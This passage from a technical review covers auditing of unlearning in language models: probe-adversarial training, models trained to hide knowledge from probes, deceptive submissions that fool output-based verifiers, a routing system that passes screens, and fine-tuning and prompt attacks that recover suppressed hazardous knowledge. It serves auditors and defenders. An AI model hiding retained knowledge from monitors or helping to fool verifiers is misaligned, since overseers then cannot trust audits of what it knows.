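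The first version of the paper claimed "no measurable capability cost" based on five general benchmarks, where removing four directions from Pythia-70M changed no score by more than 2.9 points. But Pythia-70M scores close to chance on three of the five, with 26.6% on a four-option test and about 52% on two two-option tests, so those scores had little room to fall. Training with PGA raised Pythia-70M's perplexity on other text from 191 to 216. On Mistral-7B, a much more capable model, loss on other text rose by 0.72 nats, which would roughly double perplexity if measured per token. Rupa and Andy's relearning test used a small four-layer model, so it is unclear how quickly the larger models would recover the memorized text.

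### PARS

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained against the generative probes they had used to find leaks in RMU and other models. Their method is called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). With θ for the model's weights and φ for the probes' weights, the inner problem is to find the best probes for the current model:

φ*(θ) = argmin over φ of P(θ, φ)

P is the probes' error in predicting the text to be forgotten, added up over K chosen layers. The outer problem is to change the model so that even these probes do badly:

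minimize over θ: F(θ) + αR(θ) − (β/K)·P(θ, φ*(θ))

F is the forgetting loss of NPO, and R is the ordinary prediction error on text the model should keep. The easiest way for the model to evade a probe would be to move the information to a different direction in one of the K layers. The inner problem prevents this because the best probe for that layer moves with the information.

They tested PARS on TOFU and on MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, but not on WMDP. On MUSE-News they trained against four of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. To test recovery, they fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material. In this table, SAM is NPO with an addition designed to resist relearning.

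| Model | Verbatim recall | After relearning | Knowledge | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

The paper's text reports that PARS lowered verbatim recall after relearning by 61% compared with SAM, and knowledge by 19%, but the scores in the table give reductions of 35% and 10%. Even the smaller reductions are a real gain, and they come from a test that PARS did not train on.

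But the gain falls well short of erasure. Before fine-tuning, the PARS model's knowledge score was still 63% of the original model's. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, its leakage score was 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original. On TOFU, PARS began with a lower leakage score than NPO (13.0 against 18.6), but both scored 20.4 after relearning. None of these comparisons includes a model that never saw the material, so part of each score may reflect guessing or what the fine-tuning taught.

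One TOFU result suggests that PARS itself left a detectable trace in the model. Min-K%++, a score for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, measures in standard deviations how low a probability the model gives the text's least expected words. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but a model never trained on the text would hardly give its words such low probabilities. The probe term in the outer problem has no upper limit, so training may have kept lowering the text's probability long after the probes had failed.

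There is little evidence on new probes. For the question about the year of the stag party, a probe fitted to the finished PARS model output "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead of 2005. This probe was of the kind PARS had trained against and was at layer 28, one of the four trained layers, so the result doesn't show much about other layers or other methods of reading out the answer.

### Erased or hidden

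The argument for real erasure is that a model has a limited number of places to hide information. Training against probes at many layers and positions, and refitting them throughout, leaves fewer of those places, so changing what the weights store may eventually become the easiest way to lower the loss. Two results fit this argument. PARS slowed the return of verbatim text, and Rupa and Andy's model recited less when they trained against more positions.

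Training a model to pass a probe may hide knowledge without removing it. Rupa and Andy still found the signal when they probed other positions and the deepest layer, and when they used nonlinear classifiers. Their results cover only a few memorized passages in small models. A more general problem is that no probe can detect a fact the model fails to retrieve, so training against probes rewards blocking retrieval as much as erasing the fact. A developer could train a model to pass every probe an auditor might fit and still leave the knowledge in its weights, where fine-tuning could recover it.

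The second argument is stronger for hazardous knowledge, because the model has to retrieve most of that knowledge. Training against probes may still make a model safer, as the relearning scores for PARS suggest, but a low probe score can't show that the training did so.

### Submissions built to deceive

A dishonest developer could skip unlearning and only imitate its results. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built image-classifier submissions that gave the outputs a verifier would expect after unlearning but left the internal layers unchanged. Three output-based verifiers, which checked accuracy, signs of training membership and changes in output probabilities, accepted 97.0% of these submissions when a whole class was claimed to be unlearned and 97.7% when the claim was about individual pictures.

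Zhou and colleagues' own verifier compares the original and submitted models' activations on the pictures the submitted model should have forgotten and on similar pictures it should still know. It accepts a submission only if at least two of four measures show a change concentrated on the pictures to be forgotten. It rejected 99.5% of the deceptive submissions about classes and 99.8% of those about individual pictures. An older verifier based on gradients also had internal access but rejected only 15.7% and 79.6% respectively, so internal access alone was not enough.

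These rejection rates show that the new verifier detects when a developer has changed nothing inside the model, but not that it detects whether the knowledge is gone. On CIFAR-10, it accepted more than 98% of the class submissions treated with SSD or Amnesiac, and Zhou and colleagues count these as correct decisions. But in Yong and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe still recognized far more airplanes in networks treated with the same two methods than in a retrained network. RMU would probably also pass such a verifier, because it greatly changes the activations on hazardous text.

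The deceptive submissions also targeted only the outputs. Zhou and colleagues argue that fooling their verifier would take burdensome changes throughout the model, partly because the comparison pictures and threshold stay secret until the developer submits. The 99.5% and 99.8% figures do not measure how well the verifier would do against a developer who tried to make such changes.

### Defenses for the auditor

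An auditor can publish the procedure and keep the questions secret. The auditor chooses the facts, wordings, labels and token positions only after the developer hands over a fixed copy of the model. Keeping the layers secret matters less because the auditor can probe all of them, but it stops a developer from training against only a few. Yang and Yeung used their sealed phrasings only once. Reusing questions after a failed audit would let the developer train on them.

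New questions only partly solve the problem of repeated attempts. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits 20 such models has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. The auditor therefore has to limit resubmissions or make the pass mark stricter with each one.

Keeping the wording of test questions secret also fails when a block responds to the subject itself. Yang and Yeung built a system that sent any question naming a forgotten subject to a model that had never learned the facts, and all other questions to a model that had learned them. Their screen rejected the system in 35 of 45 cases and passed it in the other 10. An auditor with access to the internals should check that a single model handles every question.

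The auditor should fit new probes on the submitted model, because a probe fitted on the original may point in a direction the developer has already cleared or reversed. If a new probe scores well below chance, the auditor can reverse it and test it on further questions that neither the developer nor the first probe has used. A high score would be evidence that the model retains the information. For a right-or-wrong probe, a score near 50% would suggest that the below-chance score came from the way the questions were held out.

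Nonlinear classifiers make it harder to hide information from just one kind of classifier, as the gap between 55% and 79% in Pythia-70M shows. They also produce more false alarms, because the best of eight classifiers will score well on some questions by chance. The auditor can control for this by repeating the whole search with shuffled labels and on a reference model.

The most important defense is a second test that does not use activations. Yong and colleagues call linear probing "a useful sanity check, but not a complete account of retraining consistency", and their results for SCRUB support this. For hazardous knowledge, the natural second test is to fine-tune the model on facts that the scoring questions do not cover. Yang and Yeung's model with lowered scores for the correct answers could pass every output test but relearned the facts instantly.

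Developers can train against fine-tuning too, as TAR does, so the auditor should also withhold the learning rates and the training text. Each extra target requires more computing resources from the developer. PARS added two hours to the training runs on each benchmark and used 15–50% more memory, for probes at only four layers.

Auditors should also ask whether the developer included a probe's loss, or any close substitute, in the training objective or used it to choose between versions of the model. If so, a low probe score is very weak evidence that the capability was removed. A score well above the reference model's is still evidence against removal, because the knowledge remained readable even after the developer tried to hide or erase it.

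## Miss rates, costs and the order of tests

An auditor deciding which tests to run needs to know what each one recovers, where it has gone wrong and how much computation it takes. The operation counts in the last row assume a model with 8 billion weights.

| | Letter probe | Stitching | Few-shot fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Recovered share | RMU 19%, ELM 17%, SimNPO 67% | RMU 102%, ELM 94%, SimNPO 101%, with help from the donor | RMU 70%, ELM 100%, TAR 24% |
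| Known misses | RMU and ELM | None confirmed, though a reverse stitch can score scrambled knowledge as erased | Runs at low learning rates, short runs on TAR |
| Known false alarms | Image classes a network never learned | A model that never learned the facts but repeats the donor's answers | A small model that improved on questions about authors it had never seen |
| Labels | About 1,000 questions with answers | Questions for scoring | Training text, plus separate questions for scoring |
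| Access | Read activations | Read and write activations, and hold the original model | Change the weights |
| Operations | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁵ for every layer | 3 × 10¹⁵ per run |

The shares for probes and stitching come from Sharma and Trivedi, and those for fine-tuning come from Che and colleagues, who report the best of six tampering attacks. The two groups used different base models and versions of RMU and ELM, so the gap between 19% and 70% for RMU doesn't measure how much better fine-tuning is than a probe. Łucki and colleagues report 17% with a linear readout and 93% after fine-tuning for a single RMU model, which is a fairer comparison.

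### Why there is no general miss rate

To compare miss rates fairly, researchers need to run every test on the same models and know which of them retain the capability. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It uses TOFU's fictitious authors and includes a reference model trained without data on the authors to be forgotten.

Their internal test is a lens, a fixed readout that turns an activation h at layer l into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

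scores = W · Norm(J_l h)

W is the model's output matrix, Norm is its usual rescaling step, and J_l is a matrix that describes how, on average, a small change at layer l affects a late layer. The questions point to a forgotten author without giving the name. If any part of the name ranks among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers examined, the name counts as accessible. Song and colleagues leave out questions where the model outputs the name anyway. They then compute

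lens score = (unlearned model's rate − reference's rate) ÷ (original's rate − reference's rate)

This is the recovered share, calculated with the reference model's result in place of chance. Of 398 public unlearned models, 85% had a higher rate than the reference model, and the median lens score was 0.69.

For some models they also give the patching score of Lee and colleagues, where 1 means the knowledge was fully erased, and the share of facts that came back after fine-tuning on other authors. GradDiff is the gradient difference method, and IdkDPO trains a model to prefer answering "I don't know".

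| Model | Lens score | Patching score | Facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0% |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80% |
| Custom method | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Custom method, trained against the lens | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The tests agree on the first five models, but the researchers picked the deep and shallow versions for their extreme patching scores, which makes agreement more likely. They also give no general-ability score for RMU, so no facts may have come back in the deep version because training had ruined its general ability. The tests disagree on the custom method, where the lens score suggests that most of the knowledge remains but the patching score suggests that most of it is gone. Training against the lens lowered the lens score, but more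 facts came back.

The table can't give a miss rate for any of the three tests, because it has only seven models and the lens is not a probe fitted on labeled answers. A single rate might not mean much either, because what a linear readout misses depends heavily on how the knowledge is hidden in the model.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) shows this with a readout similar to an option probe. For each question the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto subtracts the average activation at the end of the wrong options from the activation at the end of the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get one direction. On a new question, the readout picks the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction.

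Some of the tested models certainly had the knowledge, because they answered correctly when given a password or trigger. On questions these models knew but answered wrongly, the readout picked the right option 85–93% of the time in most cases, but 63% of the time for a model trained to imitate a weaker one. On questions a model didn't know, it was right about 30% of the time. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the readout's accuracy fell to the level for unknown questions, most completely with RMU. Dingeto classes this as erasure because no prompt or password brings the answers back. But Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, so these results are misses by the stricter standard of a removal audit.

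The same kind of readout therefore has a low miss rate on models that retrieve an answer but withhold it, and a high miss rate on models that fail to retrieve it. An average over the two groups would depend on how many models of each kind a researcher included.

The published cases put only wide bounds on the tests' miss rates. Other tests suggest that all three of Sharma and Trivedi's unlearned models retain knowledge. With a pass mark of 20%, two of them pass the letter probe, which gives its miss rate a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99%. With the same pass mark, all eight of Che and colleagues' selected models fail the fine-tuning test, but its miss rate could be as high as 31%. With a pass mark of 50%, the fine-tuning test misses one of the eight, TAR, and the interval is 0.3% to 53%. These figures treat the models as independent, although each group comes from a single base model.

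The bound on fine-tuning's miss rate is also partly circular, because most of the evidence that these models retained knowledge comes from fine-tuning. If no fine-tuning run could recover a model's knowledge, that model would not be counted. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting knowledge and then hiding it, as Deeb and Roger did with made-up birthdays. Fine-tuning detected the hidden knowledge in that case, but one success is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

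There is more evidence on models that never went through unlearning. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models trained on the target facts with 30 trained without them, which gives 900 pairs with one model from each group. The patching score ranked about 26 pairs in the wrong order, and a simpler lens about 66. Neither separated the groups perfectly, so any pass mark would misclassify at least one of the 60 models. The comparison provides little evidence about misses after unlearning, because nobody had tried to hide the facts in the 30 models trained on them.

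### Predicting which models will relearn

A cheap internal score would still be useful if it predicted how well a later attack would work. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested one such score. Their label Y records whether a text belonged to the data the model was supposed to forget. They split the information about Y in the original model's final-layer activations B into two parts:

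I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Unlearned knowledge is present only in the original model, while residual knowledge is present in both the original and the unlearned model. To estimate residual knowledge, the method fits one logistic-regression probe to each model's activations and penalizes the two probes for making different predictions. Residual knowledge is then estimated as the entropy of the labels minus the probes' average prediction error. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, so if the average error is 0.6 bits, the estimate is 0.4 bits.

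On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge ranged from 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, to 0.08 bits after RMU. A model retrained without the data had 0.002 bits, so the score passes the basic check of being close to zero when the knowledge is absent.

Goel and colleagues then attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on a few harmless samples and by removing a direction from their activations. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning at 0.60 for Llama, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen, and with the success of direction removal at 0.45, 0.56 and 0.51. Min-K%++, which uses only output probabilities, had weaker correlations in all six comparisons, between 0.24 and 0.51. The paper describes these numbers as regression coefficients in its text but labels them correlations in its table. If they are correlations,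 residual knowledge accounts for 36–50% of the variation in the success of fine-tuning and 20–31% for direction removal.

That makes the score useful for choosing which models to examine first, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 bits between methods could be estimation error. The two parts should add up to the same total for every method applied to the same original model, because the total depends only on that model. But for Llama, they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU.

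The score also ranks RMU as leaving the least behind, while Song and colleagues' lens ranks it among the methods that leave the most, with a median of 0.88, among the highest of eight methods, compared with 0.00 for NPO. Both groups used the TOFU benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' relearning runs on TOFU, RMU recovered much faster than NPO, which supports the lens. The groups used different models and settings, but a likely reason for the disagreement is that RMU scrambles activations so thoroughly that a probe on the final layer can no longer recognize the forgotten texts. The letter probe failed on RMU in much the same way. A probe for whether a text was in the training data is also a weaker guide for a capability audit, because it doesn't test whether the model can answer questions.

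Song and colleagues' lens predicted relearning reasonably well across a broad range of models. Its score had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of training steps needed for recovery and 0.35 with the share of facts revived beyond what the reference learned. The second correlation was only 0.18 among models that had already passed the output tests, which are the models a developer would be most likely to submit to an auditor.

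The lens predicted which individual facts would return only about as well as chance (AUC 0.504). Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval path shared by many facts, so fine-tuning on a few of them reopens it for the rest. If so, an auditor can judge whether a whole subject was removed but cannot certify that a particular fact is gone.

### How the pass mark decides the verdict

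The letter probe scored 33% on RMU, where guessing earns 25% and the original model scored 67%. Suppose an auditor got these scores on 400 test questions. A guesser's score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so 33% is 3.7 standard deviations above chance, which luck alone would produce about once in 9,000 tries. The verdict nevertheless depends entirely on the rule:

| Rule for failing a model | Score needed to fail | Verdict on RMU |
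|---|---|---|
| Significantly above chance | 28.6% | Fail |
| Recovered share above 20% | 33.4% | Pass |
| Recovered share above 50% | 46% | Pass |
| Clearly above a reference model | Depends on the reference | Unknown |

The rule based on chance would also fail many models that never learned the subject. Two more correct answers out of 400 would turn the pass under the 20% rule into a fail. SimNPO's 53% fails all three rules with a fixed number.

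Sampling error makes the 20% rule less precise than it looks. With 400 questions, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 33% runs from about 28% to 38%, or a recovered share of 8% to 30%. Narrowing this to 5 points of recovered share on either side would take about 1,900 questions, more than the 1,273 in the public biology part of WMDP.

Even when a pass mark is chosen with known models, a model can pass while still knowing some of the target facts. Lee and colleagues used a pass mark of 0.77 on the patching score. In their tests, models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the target facts scored 0.10–0.15, 0.46–0.50 and 1.00 respectively. If scores between these points are roughly proportional to the share of facts missing, a model could pass at 0.77 with more than a fifth of the facts intact. For hazardous knowledge, the auditor should work out how much a passing model could still know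 and decide whether that amount is acceptable.

### Combining the tests

The safest way to combine tests is to fail a model if any one of them indicates retention. The combined miss rate is then no higher than the lowest individual miss rate, because a retained capability goes undetected only if every test misses it. However, the combined false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the individual rates. Three tests with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would together have a rate between 5% and 15%.

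Two tests that each miss 30% of models will together miss 9% only if they fail independently, and tests often don't. Across Che and colleagues' 65 models, the success of one prompt attack correlated with that of another at between 0.78 and 0.97, so running five of them is not much better than running one. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across all eleven attacks. The strongest separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks, which is a good reason to include that fine-tuning. A probe and a plain question also fail together when a model can't retrieve the answer.

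How far anyone should trust a pass also depends on how often removal claims are true. Gulati and Wunder use a standard formula for the share of positive results that are correct:

precision = πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

They apply it to detecting deleted documents, with one deleted document for every 100 others. For a removal audit, π is the share of submitted models that truly lack the capability, t is the share of those models that pass, and f is the miss rate. Suppose 10% of submitted models truly lack the capability and 90% of those pass. Half of all passes are then correct if the miss rate is 10%, but only 13% are correct if it is two thirds, as in the letter probe's three cases.

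If the auditor has seen no misses in n known cases, setting the miss rate f to zero would make every pass look certain. Gulati and Wunder use 1/n for error rates with no observed errors and call this a reporting convention. The 95% upper bound, about 3/n, is more cautious.

### What the computing costs

Take a model with 8 billion weights and 64 examples of 512 tokens, which is 32,768 tokens in total. Running the model takes about two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradients for training takes about four more. This gives

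one forward pass over the data: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 32,768 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ operations

two epochs of training: 2 × 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 32,768 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ operations

A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 5 seconds for the forward pass and half a minute for training. The estimate leaves out some of the work of comparing token positions, which is minor for texts this short.

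| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Record activations for 1,200 questions of 100 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Stitch at each of 32 layers, on the 64 examples | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fine-tune once, for two epochs | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fine-tune 45 times | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Train one filtered reference model | 3 × 10²² |

Probing every layer takes almost no more compute than probing one, because one forward pass produces the activations at every layer, and each letter probe takes very little work to fit. Stitching requires running the receiver again for each layer. If the auditor saves the donor's activations and runs only the layers after each cut, the sweep takes as much compute as 16.5 forward passes, or almost three short fine-tunes.

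Measured times show a similar gap. On a single graphics card, Lee and colleagues needed 26 seconds to apply a lens to an 8-billion-weight model and 184 seconds to patch every layer. For a 1-billion-weight model, the times were 7 and 19 seconds. The patching times exclude the time needed to compute the reference model's results, which the auditor can reuse for every submission.

The 45 fine-tuning runs cover five learning rates and three training sets on the original, submitted and reference models. They would take about 24 minutes on the same processor. Running each of the nine fine-tuning settings in Che and colleagues' study once on one model takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations.

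Che and colleagues also counted how many passes through the model they needed to develop each attack:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (search for tokens using gradients) | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt (similar search) | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR (a second model proposes text) | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST (search for likely text) | 630 | 0 |
| Disturbing embeddings or activations | 600 | 600 |
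| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The last row leaves out their fine-tunes of 25 and 50 steps. The passes differ in how much text they process, so the counts are only a rough guide to compute. Still, 50 steps of fine-tuning takes far fewer passes than any of the automated prompt searches, which recovered much less.

### Labels and expert time

WMDP's questions cost Li and colleagues about $55 each. At that price, 1,200 new questions would cost about $65,000, while the 45 fine-tuning runs would cost about $2 at $5 an hour for a graphics processor. Questions can also be the main cost of a repeat audit. If the developer has seen the 400 scoring questions, replacing them would cost about $22,000.

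Experts also have to grade the written answers, which takes 25 hours for 100 answers from each of three models at five minutes an answer. Someone must check that the training text doesn't contain the test answers and, for hazardous subjects, store that text securely.

Computing becomes the larger expense only if the auditor has to train a reference model from scratch. Training one filtered model like those of O'Brien and colleagues would take about 83,000 processor-hours at the assumed speed and cost roughly $400,000. That is about 200,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning runs, so auditors have good reason to share reference models. The cost of fine-tuning is too low to justify relying on a probe alone.

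### An audit in order

Return to the developer who claims to have removed beekeeping knowledge, and suppose the model has 8 billion weights. The auditor has 1,200 questions, 400 of them sealed for scoring, and a reference model that knows general biology but not beekeeping. The scores are invented. For each test, the auditor compares the submitted model's score p₁ with the reference's score p₂ on the n scoring questions:

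difference = p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Before seeing any results, the auditor sets a margin of 10 percentage points. If the whole interval lies above 10, the model has retained the knowledge. If the whole interval lies below 10, the test has found no material retention. If the interval includes 10, the test is inconclusive.

| Test | Original | Submitted | Reference | Interval for the difference | Result |
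|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 70% | 31% | 36% | −12 to 2 | Nothing found |
| Letter probe | 68% | 39% | 37% | −5 to 9 | Nothing found |
| Direction removed | 70% | 47% | 37% | 3 to 17 | Inconclusive |
| Fine-tuned on general biology | 72% | 61% | 40% | 14 to 28 | Retained |

1. **Calibrate.** Like Gulati and Wunder, the auditor validates the tests before judging the submitted model. The original must beat the reference by a wide margin, say 20 points, and probes fitted on shuffled labels must score near chance. Fine-tuning must also recover the knowledge from a model in which the auditor has deliberately hidden it. If any of these checks fails, the auditor stops and repairs the test, because no result from it would support a verdict. In the example the original leads by 34 points on plain questions, and the other checks succeed.

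The auditor also asks the original model each question four times, moving the correct option to a different letter each time. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model gets all four versions right. Random guessing would do this for one question in 256 on average. Here the original model meets this standard on 240 of the 400 questions.

2. **Probe.** If the interval for the letter probe lay wholly above 10 and the result held up on unseen subtopics, the auditor could stop and report retention. A low result never ends the audit. The submitted model's 39% is close to the reference's 37%, so the audit continues.

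3. **Remove a direction.** At one layer, the auditor removes the direction that separates beekeeping questions from general ones, and asks the questions again. The validation questions decide which layer to use. If the original model is available, comparing the weights shows where the edit lies and narrows the search. Clear recovery would end the audit, provided random directions had no such effect. In the example, the score rises to 47%, but the interval includes 10. The auditor could buy more questions to settle the matter, but it is cheaper to move on.

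4. **Fine-tune.** The auditor starts with general biology text that contains no beekeeping, tries five learning rates, and chooses among them on the validation questions. Runs that diverge or damage general ability count as failed measurements. The submitted model reaches 61% and the reference 40%, so the audit ends with a finding of retention. The recovered share is 77%. Measured from the reference's score instead of from chance, it is 66%.

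The fine-tuned model correctly answers 82% of the 240 questions the original model knew, but only 30% of the other 160. This suggests that the gain came from knowledge the original model already had, because training text that taught the answers would probably have helped about equally on both sets.

If this run had found nothing, the auditor would have moved on to beekeeping text about other facts, and then to longer runs. The natural place to stop is when the reference starts to learn quickly, for example when it has gained 10 points, because after that it is hard to tell recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge.

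5. **Report.** The report identifies the exact model and gives the margin, the scores of all three models on every test, the settings tried and the number of training tokens. It includes the tests that found nothing and the experts' grades for written answers. Che and colleagues write that it is not yet clear how best to turn evaluation results into recommendations, so readers should have the figures they need to apply a stricter margin.

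In the example, the auditor would report that the developer suppressed the knowledge but did not remove it, because two epochs of training on 64 examples of general biology text restored most of it. If every test had found nothing, the auditor would report finding no material retention with these tests, up to the largest amount of training tried.
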